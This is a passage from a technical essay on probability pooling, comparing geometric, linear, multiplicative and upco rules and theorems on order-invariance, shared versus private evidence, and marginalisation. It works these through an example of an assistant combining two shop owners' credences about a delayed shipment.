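
Here g is a positive function that the group fixes in advance. The weights still sum to one, but some may be negative. Faria and Smith credit Kevin McConway with an earlier version from 1978 that covers countably many states.

With finitely many states and positive credences, a pool with a negative weight is well defined but behaves oddly. If owner 1 had a weight of 1.5 and owner 2 a weight of −0.5, the group would become less hopeful about the shipment whenever owner 2 became more hopeful. In *Composite Bayesian inference*, Roche (2019) excludes negative weights by requiring the group to think one state less probable than another whenever everyone in it does. Dietrich excludes them by letting credences fall to zero and requiring the pool to be continuous.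 As owner 2's credence in a state approached zero, a negative weight would push the group's credence in that state towards one, even if owner 1 thought the other states just as probable.

### Order-invariant rules outside the geometric family

Genest's condition excludes some rules that a group might want. The mildest departure is to include the extra factor g, which *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* suggests could represent the opinion of whoever does the pooling. The shop's assistant might, for example, double the pooled credence in "lost" as a precaution before rescaling. Since the factor is a constant for each state, the assistant can apply it before or after the scan and get the same result. However, the group's credences can then differ from those its members all share. If both owners had credences of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the group's would be (0.545, 0.273, 0.182).

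Weights that depend on the profile do not have this drawback. Suppose the owners want the assistant to treat them equally unless they disagree drastically, in which case it should favour owner 1, who has used the carrier for years. To measure the disagreement, the assistant divides owner 1's credence in each state by owner 2's. On Monday the ratios are 6, 1 and 1/6, so the largest is 36 times the smallest. After the scan they are 3.10, 0.52 and 0.086, and the largest is still 36 times the smallest, because a shared likelihood cancels out of every ratio. The assistant could therefore use weights of 0.8 and 0.2 whenever the largest ratio is more than 20 times the smallest, and equal weights otherwise. With the shop's numbers, it would end up with a credence of 0.693 in "on time" whether it pooled before or after the scan.

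The weights don't have to switch suddenly at 20. If D is the largest ratio divided by the smallest, a weight of D/(D + 1) for owner 1 rises smoothly from one half towards one as the disagreement grows. A larger group could use the same measure to give less weight to whoever is furthest from the rest. But most ways of adjusting weights to the profile give different answers in the two orders. Suppose the assistant gave a weight of 0.8 to the owner with the highest credence in any single state, and equal weights if they tied. On Monday both owners have a top credence of 0.6, so pool-first would use equal weights and reach 0.537. On Tuesday owner 1's top credence is 0.774 and owner 2's is 0.375, so update-first would give owner 1 a weight of 0.8 and reach 0.693.

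Roche describes a rule that lets each person's weight vary from state to state. It suits people whose opinions are precise about some outcomes and vague about others. The group picks a reference state, say "late", and each person gives the odds of every other state against it. For each of those states, the rule then takes a weighted geometric average of the odds, with weights that sum to one.

Suppose owner 1 knows more about delays and owner 2 knows more about losses. The assistant could weight them 0.8 and 0.2 for the odds of on time against late, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the odds of lost against late. The scan doubles both owners' odds of on time against late and halves their odds of lost against late, so it does the same to the group's odds. The pooled probability of on time is 0.622 in either order. A linear pool can't vary its weights this way, since averaging with different weights for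 different events can produce probabilities that don't sum to 1, as Dietrich and List note.

All the rules in this table are order-invariant for evidence like the scan, which leaves every state possible.

| Rule | On time before the scan | On time after the scan | Promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 0.310 | 0.537 | No |
| The same, with "lost" doubled | 0.237 | 0.473 | No |
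| Weights that depend on disagreement | 0.486 | 0.693 | Yes |
| Different weights for each state | 0.368 | 0.622 | Yes |
| Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.812 | 0.902 | Yes |

Order does matter for the rule that depends on disagreement when evidence rules a state out. If the carrier confirms that the shipment is not lost, the owners' ratios for the two remaining states are 6 and 1 before rescaling. The largest is now only 6 times the smallest, so the rule returns to equal weights. Updating first then gives on time a credence of 0.449, while pooling first gives 0.583. Roche's rule can handle this message, but it would fail if the evidence ruled out the reference state, because odds relative to that state would be undefined.

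This is why Dietrich can do without Genest's condition. His theorem for evidence that everyone learns covers evidence that rules states out as well as evidence like the scan. He adds only continuity and the requirement that the group's credences be uniform when every member's are, and the only rules that meet these conditions are the geometric pools with weights that sum to one. He notes that the same assumptions are not enough in the older setting, where all credences and likelihoods are positive, because the weights can still vary with the profile.

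### Is the geometric pool the only one?

Many papers leave these conditions out. *LLM-Prior* credits Genest with showing that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) calls it the only way of merging priors that commutes with Bayesian updating. Faria and Smith make the same unqualified claim in their introduction, but give the conditions a few pages later. Roche states the 1986 result more carefully, as a claim about rules that set the group's credence in an outcome from the members' credences in that outcome.

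A dictatorship with an extra factor g is order-invariant, as is every rule in the table, so geometric pools are not the only order-invariant rules. They are the only ones that treat each state separately and in the same way, given some regularity conditions. Someone who rejects separate treatment has no reason to think that order-invariance requires a geometric pool, at least for evidence that leaves every state possible. Faria and Smith call separate treatment a strong and rather arbitrary condition, particularly when each state combines the values of several variables. Dietrich and List describe the extra axioms as technical and "arguably not independently compelling".

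The geometric pool gives the same answer in either order for the priors that language models write in *LLM-Prior*. In one of the paper's tests, two agents have opposite hunches about whether a coin favours heads. Each hunch is a beta distribution, which works like a record of imaginary past tosses, with a count a for heads and b for tails. The equal-weight geometric pool averages the agents' counts. Ten real tosses with eight heads add 8 to each agent's a and 2 to each agent's b, so the averages also rise by 8 and 2, whether the agents pool before or after the tosses.

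For more complicated priors, though, the paper's algorithm can't calculate the geometric pool exactly, so it approximates it with a simpler distribution. Approximating the pool and then updating will not in general give the same result as updating first and approximating afterwards. The order can therefore matter in practice, even though under the theorem it doesn't matter for the exact pool. How much it matters depends on how good the approximation is.

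### Evidence that makes nothing certain

Sometimes people can't easily put a likelihood on what they have learned. For example, both owners might hear a garbled voicemail in which the carrier seems to say the shipment has not been lost. Philosophers often model such cases with Jeffrey conditioning, named after Richard Jeffrey. The voicemail changes each owner's credences in "arrives" and "lost" without making the owner certain of either, and the states within each event stay in the same proportion to one another. If an owner's credence in arrival rises by a tenth of its value, so do their credences in on time and in late.

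Describing the voicemail by the new credence people should have after hearing it, such as 0.8 in arrival, doesn't capture shared evidence well. The same voicemail would lower owner 1's credence in arrival from 0.9 and raise owner 2's from 0.4. The order of pooling and learning also changes the answer. If both owners move to 0.8 and the assistant then takes the equal-weight geometric pool, the group's credence in "lost" is 0.216. If the assistant pools first and then moves the group to 0.8, that credence is exactly 0.2.

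The other way is to describe how much the voicemail changes the odds. Suppose it triples the odds of arrival against loss. Owner 1's odds go from 9 to 27 and owner 2's from 2/3 to 2, so their credences in arrival become 0.964 and 0.667. The group's credence in on-time arrival is now 0.391 in either order. Wagner proved that, for discrete distributions in general, a pooling rule is externally Bayesian if and only if it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning on evidence described by ratios of new to old odds. This equivalence does not hold if the evidence is described by new probabilities.

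The reason is that a new probability mixes the evidence with the prior of the person who received it. Dividing the new odds by the old odds removes the prior and leaves something that works like a likelihood. For example, tripling the odds of arrival against loss has the same effect as a likelihood of (3, 3, 1). Conversely, if each state is treated as a separate event, the odds ratios can express any positive likelihood, so a rule that commutes for all such ratios must be externally Bayesian.

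An assistant that wants the order not to matter should therefore record how an owner judges the evidence, not only what the owner ends up believing. Suppose owner 2 thinks the message was three times as probable if the shipment was going to arrive as if it wasn't, and is now two-thirds sure it will arrive. The assistant can't apply the two-thirds figure to the group or to owner 1, but it can use the threefold ratio to update either one's belief, provided owner 1 agrees with that ratio.

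### The choice of weights

Even a group that accepts all of Genest's conditions has to choose its weights, and for the shop this choice matters more than the order did. As owner 1's weight rises from zero to one, the geometric pool's credence in "on time" after the scan rises from 0.25 to 0.774. Each weight gives the same credence in either order. With a weight of 0.52 for owner 1, the credence is 0.548 and the assistant declines to promise, but with a weight of 0.53 it is 0.554 and the assistant promises.

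*Information from coincidences* describes the geometric pool as the distribution with the smallest weighted average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the individual opinions. This property doesn't help the group choose the pool's weights, because the group needs those same weights to compute the average.

The right weights depend on their purpose. Dietrich and List distinguish epistemic grounds for a pool, such as tracking the truth, from procedural grounds, such as representing the members fairly. On epistemic grounds, the better forecaster should get more weight. On procedural grounds, the shop's owners might get equal weights or weights in proportion to their shares. If owner 1 held 60% of the shares, weighting by shares would be enough to change a refusal into a promise.

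Fixed weights also prevent the group from learning who is the better forecaster. Owner 1 had expected the scan more strongly than owner 2, but a geometric pool with fixed weights doesn't increase owner 1's weight for this. According to Faria and Smith, the statistician Dennis Lindley complained in 1985 that it seemed perverse for a group to fix its weights in advance, when later evidence may show who has the most expertise. But if the weights change with the evidence, the order matters again. Suppose the assistant raised owner 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.66 after the scan, as updating a linear pool would. Pooling the posteriors with the new weights would give a credence of 0.625 for "on time", while Monday's stored pool would give 0.537.

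The weights that depend on disagreement avoid this only because they don't depend on how well anyone has predicted the evidence. Faria and Smith answer Lindley by requiring order-invariance only for evidence that respects an agreed causal structure. They split a problem into variables with an agreed causal order and let the weights for one variable depend on the values of earlier variables. An owner who understands storms could then have more weight on delays if there is a storm.

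If a group has a record of past cases, it can estimate the weights from that record. Roche does this for features of a case instead of people, treating each feature as an agent with its own opinion and choosing the non-negative weights that would have best predicted the known outcomes. On a set of breast cancer diagnoses, a feature's weight had no clear relation to how well that feature distinguished the diagnoses by itself, because a good feature adds little if it repeats information from the others. Similarly, a good forecaster could add little to a group if another member reads the same newspaper.

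This procedure doesn't require the weights to sum to one, so a group that adopts them may get a different answer depending on whether it pools before or after learning. Roche recommends weights that sum to one as a default when there is no such record, but warns that using them amounts to assuming the sources are as redundant as possible. If the sources are only weakly related, the pool is then less confident than it should be. Giving every source a weight of one amounts to assuming they are all independent, which can make the pool overconfident.

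## Does it matter which principals have seen the evidence?

Geometric pooling is guaranteed to give the same answer before or after learning only when everyone learns the evidence. If the carrier emails the tracking scan to owner 1 alone, owner 1's credence in on time rises from 0.6 to 0.774, while owner 2's stays at 0.1. The equal-weight geometric pool then gives on time a credence of 0.423, whereas applying the scan to Monday's pool would have given 0.537. The pool raises owner 1's credences, which now include the scan's likelihood as a factor, to the power of one half, so the scan gets only half the weight it should.

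The multiplicative pool gets this case right. Its credence in "on time" is 0.286 on Monday and 0.5 once owner 1 has read the email, the same result as updating the Monday credence by Bayes' rule. But if the carrier also sends the email to owner 2, the pool counts the same scan twice and its credence rises to 0.696.

| Credence in on time | Geometric pool, equal weights | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|
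| Neither owner has seen the scan | 0.310 | 0.286 |
| One owner has seen it | 0.423 | 0.500 |
| Both owners have seen it | 0.537 | 0.696 |
| Correct answer: Monday's pool updated once | 0.537 | 0.500 |

The shop's threshold for promising delivery is 0.55. An assistant that used the multiplicative pool would therefore promise if both owners had opened the email and decline if only one had, even though the scan is the same. Dietrich and List warn that such failures let outsiders manipulate a group by controlling who learns what and when. A carrier that wanted the shop to promise delivery would only have to copy the second owner on the email.

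### Six kinds of evidence

Dietrich sorts evidence by who learns it and by what form it takes. Evidence is public if everyone in the group learns it, private if exactly one person does, and partly spread if some but not all do. The evidence may be an event to which the group already gives a credence, such as "the shipment is not lost". If it is not, it can enter only as a likelihood, as the scan does. For each kind of evidence, Dietrich asks which pooling rules make the group's credences change by Bayes' rule when the evidence arrives.

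Whenever a rule exists, it has the form of the geometric pool, but its weights have to sum to one only where the table lists that requirement.

| | Everyone learns it | Exactly one person learns it | Any number of people may learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is an event | At least one weight above zero (Theorem 2) | Every weight above zero (Theorem 3) | Every weight above zero (Theorem 1) |
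| The evidence is only a likelihood | Weights sum to one (Theorem 5) | Every weight equals one (Theorem 6) | No rule (Theorem 4) |

The theorems assume that there are at least three states and that at least one state gets some credence from everyone. Most of the theorems also assume continuity and that the pool is uniform when every member is. Theorem 6 doesn't need continuity, and Theorem 4 needs neither.

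Dietrich argues that private evidence should affect the group's beliefs because evidence matters by being true, and it is no less true when only one person has seen it. He also thinks two people rarely learn exactly the same thing. If Anne and Peter both watch a car arrive, they see it from slightly different angles. Some groups do share all their evidence before they pool, and Dietrich accepts that they need only the first column of the table.

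Events are the easy case because their likelihoods are all 0 or 1, and raising these to a positive exponent doesn't change them. If the carrier tells only owner 1 that the shipment is not lost, owner 1's credence in "lost" drops to zero, and so does the geometric pool's. The pool's credence in "on time" becomes 0.449, the same as if the assistant had applied the news to Monday's pool. A linear pool would still give "lost" a credence of 0.3, even though one of the owners knows it is false.

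### Why no rule handles every likelihood

With other likelihoods, the exponents matter. When some members update on a likelihood L and the assistant then pools, the pooled belief contains L raised to the sum of those members' weights. The group counts the evidence exactly once only if that sum is one. If every member sees the evidence, all the weights must therefore sum to one. If only one member sees it, that member's weight must be one, and since it could be any member, every weight must be one. A group of two or more can't meet both conditions.

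Some evidence is seen by several principals but not all of them. If the shop had three owners with equal weights and two of them saw the scan, the geometric pool would give it two-thirds of its proper force, and the multiplicative pool would count it twice. Dietrich and List say that such cases need a more complicated rule, built recursively from which principals share which evidence.

A different pooling formula wouldn't help either. Suppose both owners see the same scan, and their credences in on time become 0.774 and 0.25. Now suppose instead that each owner sees a different scan, and that the two scans have the same likelihood and are independent given the shipment's true state. The owners' credences are again 0.774 and 0.25, but the shop has twice as much evidence. Starting from the geometric pool of Monday's credences, the right answer is 0.537 in the first case and 0.731 in the second.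 A pooling rule takes only credences as input, so it must give the same answer in both cases. Dietrich's proof similarly reaches one profile by a single public update and by a series of private ones, and shows that the group would have to count the evidence both once and n times.

Dietrich leaves open the possibility that groups can be fully Bayesian. The problem arises only because the group has no credences about the scan itself. If it had them, it could treat the scan as an event. In the shop, the assistant would split each of the three states in two, by whether the scan is favourable, and ask the owners on Monday for their credences in all six. Owner 1, for example, would give 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to "on time with a favourable scan". If the scan is then favourable, whoever sees it drops the three states with an unfavourable scan. The equal-weight geometric pool then gives "on time" a credence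 of 0.537 whether owner 1, owner 2 or both have seen the scan.

The multiplicative pool also gives a constant answer with six states, but the answer is 0.696. Both owners give an on-time shipment a 0.8 chance of producing a favourable scan. Multiplying their credences raises this to 0.94, so the group treats the scan as stronger evidence than either owner does. The pool still meets Dietrich's condition for events, which requires only that the group update its own prior correctly, however odd that prior is.

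Splitting the states works only for evidence that the assistant has foreseen. The assistant would have to list every email, phone call and rumour that might reach an owner, and get both owners' credences about each. Most groups will have credences about much less than that, so the lower row of the table is the relevant one for them.

### Zero credences

In the six-state version, owner 1's zeros bring the scan's evidence into the group's credences. But a zero rules out a state even when no evidence supports it, for example if owner 2 simply declares on-time delivery impossible. A tiny credence does not rule a state out. If owner 2's credences were (0.001, 0.4, 0.599), the equal-weight geometric pool would give on-time delivery a credence of 0.04, which scans could then raise.

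Dietrich defends this veto by arguing that someone who is fully certain presumably has definitive evidence. He also proves that a rule handles private events correctly if and only if it handles public events correctly and adopts every member's certainties. His argument about evidence is convincing when an owner has just read the carrier's confirmation, but much less so when an owner is fed up with the carrier. A probability of zero looks the same in both cases, so an assistant has good reason to ask where it came from before pooling it.

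Vetoes can also rule out every state, which leaves nothing to pool. If owner 1 is certain that the shipment will be late and owner 2 is certain that it will be on time, each state gets zero from one of them. Any special rule for such cases would violate the requirement that small changes in the owners' credences never cause jumps in the pool. Suppose that owner 1 gives "on time" a credence of 0.001 and "late" 0.999, while owner 2 gives "on time" 0.999999 and "late" 0.000001. The equal-weight geometric pool then gives "on time" 0.97. If owner 1 instead gives "on time" 0.000001 and owner 2 gives "late" 0.001, the pool gives "on time" 0.03. Both pairs of opinions are very close to the same pair of opposite certainties, so no single answer for that pair could be close to both 0.97 and 0.03.

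Dietrich's Theorem 7 identifies the rules that can cover these profiles as well. If the evidence is public and comes as a likelihood, only dictatorships qualify. If the evidence is a public event, the rule may also raise the dictator's credences to some fixed power before rescaling them. No rule works for the other four kinds of evidence. Dietrich thinks groups can reasonably exclude such profiles, because nobody should have grounds for ruling out the true state. It is fair to expect this of careful people, but an assistant has to deal with whatever its principals tell it.

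### Treating the credences as evidence

An assistant could also treat the owners' credences as data. If owner 1's credence in on time jumps from 0.6 to 0.774, the assistant learns that something favourable has probably happened, even if it never sees the email. *Supra-Bayesian* pooling, which Dietrich and List trace to a 1974 paper by Morris, applies this idea to the whole profile. An observer with a prior P over the states conditions on the reports:

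P(s | C₁, …, Cₙ) = k × P(s) × P(C₁, …, Cₙ | s).

The last factor is the probability that the members would report exactly these credences if s were the true state. Suppose the assistant's prior that a shipment will be on time is 0.4 and, according to its records, owner 1 reports a credence of about 0.77 for 30% of the shipments that turn out to be on time and for 10% of the others. Such a report triples the odds, from 2/3 to 2, and raises the assistant's credence to 0.667. If owner 1 made such reports equally often in both cases, the assistant would stay at 0.4 however confident owner 1 was. The formula also accounts for double counting. If the records showed that both owners read the same emails and their credences always rose and fell together, the second owner's report would add almost nothing to the first.

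The last factor is hard to get because it covers every combination of credences that the owners might report. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could find such a model in practice or agree on one. Dietrich also objects that the result is the observer's opinion, not the group's. This matters if the observer is an assistant acting for principals, because its own prior and its own view of how reliable each owner is would help decide what the shop does.

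### When the geometric pool matches the supra-Bayesian answer

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, take supra-Bayesianism as the standard for learning from other people and ask when a simple pool gives the same result. They describe one setting in which the geometric pool matches it. Everyone starts from the same prior, which gives every state some probability. Each person then privately learns a true event. The others know which events that person might have learned, but not which one it was. Everyone then announces their complete posterior.

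One of their examples has four equally probable states. One person learns that the true state is 1, 2 or 3, and another learns that it is 1 or 4. Together, the two have enough evidence to be certain of state 1. The geometric pool gives state 1 a credence of one, because it gives zero to any state that either person has ruled out. The linear pool gives state 1 only (1/3 + 1/2)/2, or 5/12. Critics usually count this veto as a defect of geometric pooling, but here it makes the method work.

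Among the states that nobody has ruled out, each posterior is the common prior divided by some constant. A weighted geometric average of these posteriors, with weights that sum to one, is therefore proportional to the common prior. Any such weights work as long as none is zero, so the group can misjudge who is the expert and still get the right answer. Baccelli and Stewart prove that in this setting the linear pool is right only if everyone learned the same event. The multiplicative pool fails too, because it squares the common prior. If both owners had started at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and owner 1 alone had learned that the shipment was not lost, the right credence in on-time arrival would be 0.667, but the multiplicative pool would give 0.8.

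Among several objections in *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the harmonic pool passes the same test. This pool divides the product of two people's credences in each state by the sum of those credences, then rescales. But it fails the test of order. For the shop's scan, it gives 0.471 when the assistant pools first and 0.546 when the assistant updates first. A group that cares about both tests therefore still has a reason to prefer the geometric pool.

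They also point out that when priors differ, the geometric pool merges the priors along with the evidence. A scientist who wants only a colleague's data might object to this, but the objection has less force for a group than for an individual, because an assistant acting for both owners does want to merge their priors.

Their most practical point is that announcing a complete posterior already reveals the evidence, because the states with zero credence are the ones the evidence excluded. It would therefore be easier for people to say what they had learned. In the shop, owner 1 could tell the assistant that the carrier has confirmed the shipment is not lost, instead of sending a list of credences and leaving the assistant to work this out.

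### Half the data, or too much of it

Baccelli and Stewart's result covers only events. Pettigrew and Weisberg also consider evidence that leaves every hypothesis possible. Two people with the same prior about a coin's bias each watch 100 different tosses, and one sees 70 heads while the other sees 30. With equal weights, the geometric pool of their posteriors is what either would have believed after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The proportion of heads is right, but the pool reflects only 100 tosses' worth of evidence when the two people saw 200 between them. With 50 people and equal weights, the pool would reflect only a fiftieth of the evidence.

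Pettigrew and Weisberg use this loss to explain a result from computer simulations by the philosopher Igor Douven. In the simulations, agents in groups of 50 privately tossed a coin, updated their beliefs, and pooled them geometrically. The groups were more accurate when agents overreacted to their own tosses than when they followed Bayes' rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that overreacting partly makes up for the loss from pooling. They show that the agents would do even better if each updated as if it had seen its own toss 50 times and then pooled with everybody.

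The multiplicative pool counts all 200 tosses if both people started with a uniform prior. But it double-counts evidence if they adopt the pooled credence and later pool again. Suppose one person tosses heads and the other tails, and they pool and adopt the result. Then each tosses tails, and they pool again. Both people's credences already reflect the first two tosses, so the second pooling counts those tosses twice. The result is the credence that six tosses with two heads would support, although there were only four tosses and one head. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion of heads right through repeated rounds, but understates how many tosses there were. The shop's assistant could double-count evidence with the multiplicative pool if it told the owners its pooled credence every evening and they moved towards it before reporting again.

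Dietrich and List adjust multiplicative pooling for people who share a prior. Multiplying n posteriors counts that prior n times, so they divide the product by the prior raised to the power n − 1. This keeps each person's private evidence and counts the prior once, but the group has to know the prior.

It matters a lot which principals have seen the evidence, as the table shows. In every row, both owners report the same credences, (0.774, 0.194, 0.032).

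| How both owners came to report 0.774 for on time | Correct group credence | Rule that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Both started at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and saw the same scan | 0.774 | Geometric pool |
| Both started at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and saw separate scans | 0.881 | Multiplicative pool, divided by the shared prior |
| Both started with a uniform prior and had separate evidence | 0.940 | Multiplicative pool |

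Dietrich and List argue that the rule that a group should adopt any opinion all its members share holds only when the members have the same information. If several climate experts each reach a credence of 0.9 from a much lower prior, using independent evidence, the group's credence should be above 0.9. If instead two experts both started at 0.95 and separate pieces of evidence against the claim lowered each of them to 0.9, the group's credence should fall to 0.81.

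### The order of consulting peers

In *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025), Pettigrew and Weisberg give another argument for the multiplicative pool, which they call "upco", concerning the order in which somebody consults several advisers. In their example, a reader who is 40% confident that a candidate will win an election reads a columnist who says 80%. Averaging would move the reader to 60%, while upco gives 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. The reader then adjusts their other opinions by Jeffrey conditioning, which keeps the relative probabilities within "wins" and within "loses" the same.

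Next the reader finds a second column, about a candidate in another race. Before reading either column, the reader gave 0.3 to both candidates winning, 0.1 to only the first, 0.2 to only the second and 0.4 to neither. The second columnist gives the second candidate a 60% chance. With upco, the reader ends up giving 18/29, or about 0.62, to both winning, whichever column they read first. With averaging, the reader's credence that the second candidate will win is 0.592 if they read the column about that candidate last and 0.627 if they read it first.

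Upco gives the same answer in either order because each column only multiplies the reader's credences, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. The first columnist's 80% means multiplying the reader's credences by 0.8 in the cases where the first candidate wins and by 0.2 in the rest. The second columnist's 60% means multiplying by 0.6 and 0.4 in the same way.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule with this property that meets four further conditions:

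- If one person's credence is 1/2, the result rises with the other person's.
- Two credences of 1/2 give a result of 1/2.
- The result never jumps when a credence changes slightly.
- Swapping the two people's credences makes no difference.

The last condition is the most restrictive. It suits peers who are equally competent and equally well informed. Pettigrew and Weisberg note that without it, other rules qualify, including stubbornly ignoring all advice, which leads to the same beliefs whether pooling comes before or after learning.

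None of this prevents double counting. Upco treats a columnist's 80% as evidence that favours a win by four to one. That is right if the columnist started at 50% and relied on evidence that the reader doesn't have. If both columnists and the reader all relied on the same opinion poll, upco would count it three times, and the reader would get the same wrong answer in either order.

### Pooling the evidence itself

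The shop needs to know what evidence its owners have seen, which their credences don't show. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that groups combine evidence before they combine credences. In its example, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin with 30 heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses with 3 heads. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3, and so would any average of their opinions. But the average doesn't show how far the group should change its credence when it learns more. If the next ten tosses all landed heads, a group relying on Beatrice's tosses alone would have seen 13 heads in 20, or 65%. A group with both sets of tosses would have seen 43 in 120, or 36%.

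The group combines the evidence by counting every toss once. If Ahmed and Beatrice watched different tosses, the group has 33 heads in 110 tosses. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among Ahmed's hundred, it has 30 in 100. Babic and colleagues remark that upco, a rule other philosophers had proposed that multiplies odds, agrees with their method when the prior is uniform and people's evidence is independent. These are the conditions under which upco avoids double counting.

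Under this approach, the shop's owners would forward each scan to the assistant, which would check the tracking number and apply each scan once to the pool it stored on Monday. It would no longer matter who had opened which email. The owners would have to agree on what a scan shows, but order-invariance already requires that.

Sometimes an owner can't or won't pass on the evidence. If the assistant has kept Monday's credences, it can still recover the scan's likelihood, 4 : 2 : 1, by dividing an owner's new credences by the old ones. But both owners' credences give these ratios whether they saw the same scan or separate ones with the same likelihood. The credence in "on time" should be 0.537 if they saw the same scan and 0.731 if they saw separate ones, so the assistant would need to ask which it was before deciding whether to promise delivery. Babic and colleagues accept that their method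 can't tell a group exactly how to combine its opinions when nobody can say how far the evidence overlaps, but they think it can still help to show which combinations would be reasonable.

After pooling the evidence, the assistant must also merge the owners' priors. Dietrich and List suggest geometric pooling for this, assuming that the members' priors rest on the same background information. That assumption is doubtful for the shop, because owner 1 has used the carrier for years and Monday's credences already reflect that private experience. If owner 1 has kept the delivery records, the assistant can treat them as evidence too, as long as it also gets owner 1 to say what they would have believed without the records. But owner 1 can't forward an impression formed over years of phone calls as they could a scan, so it stays in their prior, and the assistant still needs a pooling rule to merge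 that prior with owner 2's.

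## What else must an order-invariant rule give up?

On Monday the equal-weight geometric pool gives the shop credences of (0.310, 0.380, 0.310) for on time, late and lost. Both owners give "late" a credence of 0.3, but the pooled credence is 0.380. The customer cares only about on-time delivery, so the assistant might instead ask each owner only for the probability of that. They would answer 0.6 and 0.1, and the geometric pool would then give "on time" 0.290 rather than 0.310.

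The linear pool has neither oddity. It gives "late" 0.3 and "on time" 0.35, however the assistant divides the other possibilities. With three or more states, every order-invariant rule except a dictatorship, not just the geometric pool, makes some answers depend on how the states are divided. Every order-invariant rule that treats the members alike and the states alike will also sometimes change a probability on which all the members agree.

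### Pooling one event at a time

A rule has the marginalisation property if merging states before pooling gives the same group credences as merging them afterwards. The linear pool has this property. Owner 1 gives "late or lost" a credence of 0.4 and owner 2 gives it 0.9. Their average is 0.65, which is also the sum of the group's credences in "late" (0.3) and "lost" (0.35).

Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that marginalisation is equivalent to pooling one event at a time, as Wagner (2014) explains in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*. The group's credence in an event then depends only on the members' credences in that event. Dietrich and List connect this with the democratic idea that people's opinions on an issue should determine the group's opinion on it. Pooling this way is also convenient, because the assistant could ask about on-time delivery today and, if an insurer wanted to know, about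 loss next week.

The requirement sounds mild, and it even allows a different formula for each event. But suppose there are at least three states, and the group gives zero to any state that everyone gives zero. Then only linear pools meet it. Wagner proves this by comparing two profiles. Let f, g and h be the formulas for on time, late and lost, let x be the list of the owners' credences in on time, and let y be the list for late. The group's credences must sum to one:

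f(x) + g(y) + h(1 − x − y) = 1.

Now suppose each owner moves all their credence in on time over to late. Nobody's credence in lost has changed, so the group's hasn't either, and the group must give on time zero:

g(x + y) + h(1 − x − y) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives g(x + y) = f(x) + g(y). Setting y to zero shows that f and g are the same formula, and the same argument covers every other pair of states, so a single formula satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). This is Cauchy's equation again, but applied to the credences themselves instead of the logarithms of their ratios, so it leads to weighted sums rather than powers. No extra regularity condition is needed, because group credences can't be negative, which excludes the erratic solutions.

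The requirement is much weaker when there are only two states, and Lehrer and Wagner (1983) note in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* that many nonlinear rules then satisfy it. For example, if the only states are "on time" and "not on time", the geometric pool's credence in "on time" depends only on the owners' credences in that state.

A group that drops the condition about zeros can also mix a fixed opinion into the average, for instance by giving the owners 80% of the weight and the industry's delivery statistics 20%. Rounding removes far more options than this adds. Wagner reports a theorem, proved with Shattuck, that if the members' and the group's credences can take only finitely many values, such as whole percentages, the only rules that pool state by state are dictatorships and rules that always return the same fixed opinion. An assistant that averages whole percentages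 and rounds the results will therefore sometimes break marginalisation, though only by about a percentage point.

### The conflict with order-invariance

A linear pool gives the same answer in both orders only if one person has all the weight, so marginalisation conflicts with order-invariance. Genest showed in 1984 that a group that requires both properties must ignore every opinion but one. No rule can therefore satisfy both properties, preserve complete agreement, and avoid a dictatorship.

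Russell and colleagues reach the same conclusion from weaker assumptions in their Fact 1. They require the two orders to agree only when everyone learns an event for certain. This condition, which they call conditionalisation, doesn't cover evidence like the scan. They also don't need to assume that the group preserves agreement, because conditionalisation already implies the condition about zeros. Suppose both owners give "lost" zero. Learning that the shipment is not lost would change neither owner's credences, so updating first would leave the group's credences unchanged. Pooling first must give the same result, which it can do only if the group already gave "lost" zero. The rule must then be a linear pool, and so a dictatorship. An assistant therefore can't avoid the conflict by accepting only hard facts, such as the carrier's confirmations.

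In the geometric pool, the failure comes from the owners' disagreement about the ratio of late to lost. If the assistant merges late and lost first, it takes the geometric average of 0.4 and 0.9, which is 0.6. If it pools them separately, it gets 0.3 and 0.245, which add up to only 0.545. The separate averages can never add up to more than the merged one, and they add up to the same amount only if the owners agree on the ratio. Here, owner 1 thinks late is three times as probable as lost, and owner 2 thinks it is half as probable. Merging the states first leaves this disagreement out of the calculation, so "not on time" gets a higher probability and "on time" a lower one.

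### Agreement on a single event

Event-wise unanimity requires the group to adopt any credence in an event that all its members share. This is a stronger demand than preserving complete agreement about everything, which the geometric pool does. According to Fact 2 of Russell and colleagues, no rule satisfies all four of these conditions:

- **Conditionalisation:** if everyone learns the same event, pooling first and updating first give the same result.
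- **Anonymity:** swapping which person holds which credences makes no difference to the group.
- **Neutrality:** rearranging everyone's credences among the states in the same way rearranges the group's credences in that way too.
- **Event-wise unanimity:** if everyone gives an event the same credence, so does the group.

The proof relies on symmetry, and the shop owners' Monday credences, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), are mirror images. Swapping the owners and then swapping "on time" with "lost" restores the original profile. By anonymity and neutrality, the group's credences must stay the same when "on time" and "lost" are swapped, so these two states get equal credence. Unanimity fixes "late" at 0.3, which leaves 0.7 to split evenly between the other two. The group must therefore hold (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), which is the plain average.

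A problem arises when evidence turns one pair of mirror-image credences into another. With slightly different credences for the owners, (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), the same reasoning gives the group (5/14, 4/14, 5/14). The carrier then confirms that the shipment is not lost.

| After the confirmation | On time | Late | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Owner 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
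| Group, if it updates its earlier pool | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0 |
| Group, if it pools the new credences | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The owners' beliefs are again mirror images, this time with "on time" and "late" swapped, and both owners give "lost" the same probability. Symmetry therefore requires a probability of 1/2 for "on time", while conditionalisation requires 5/9. The result also holds for larger groups and more states.

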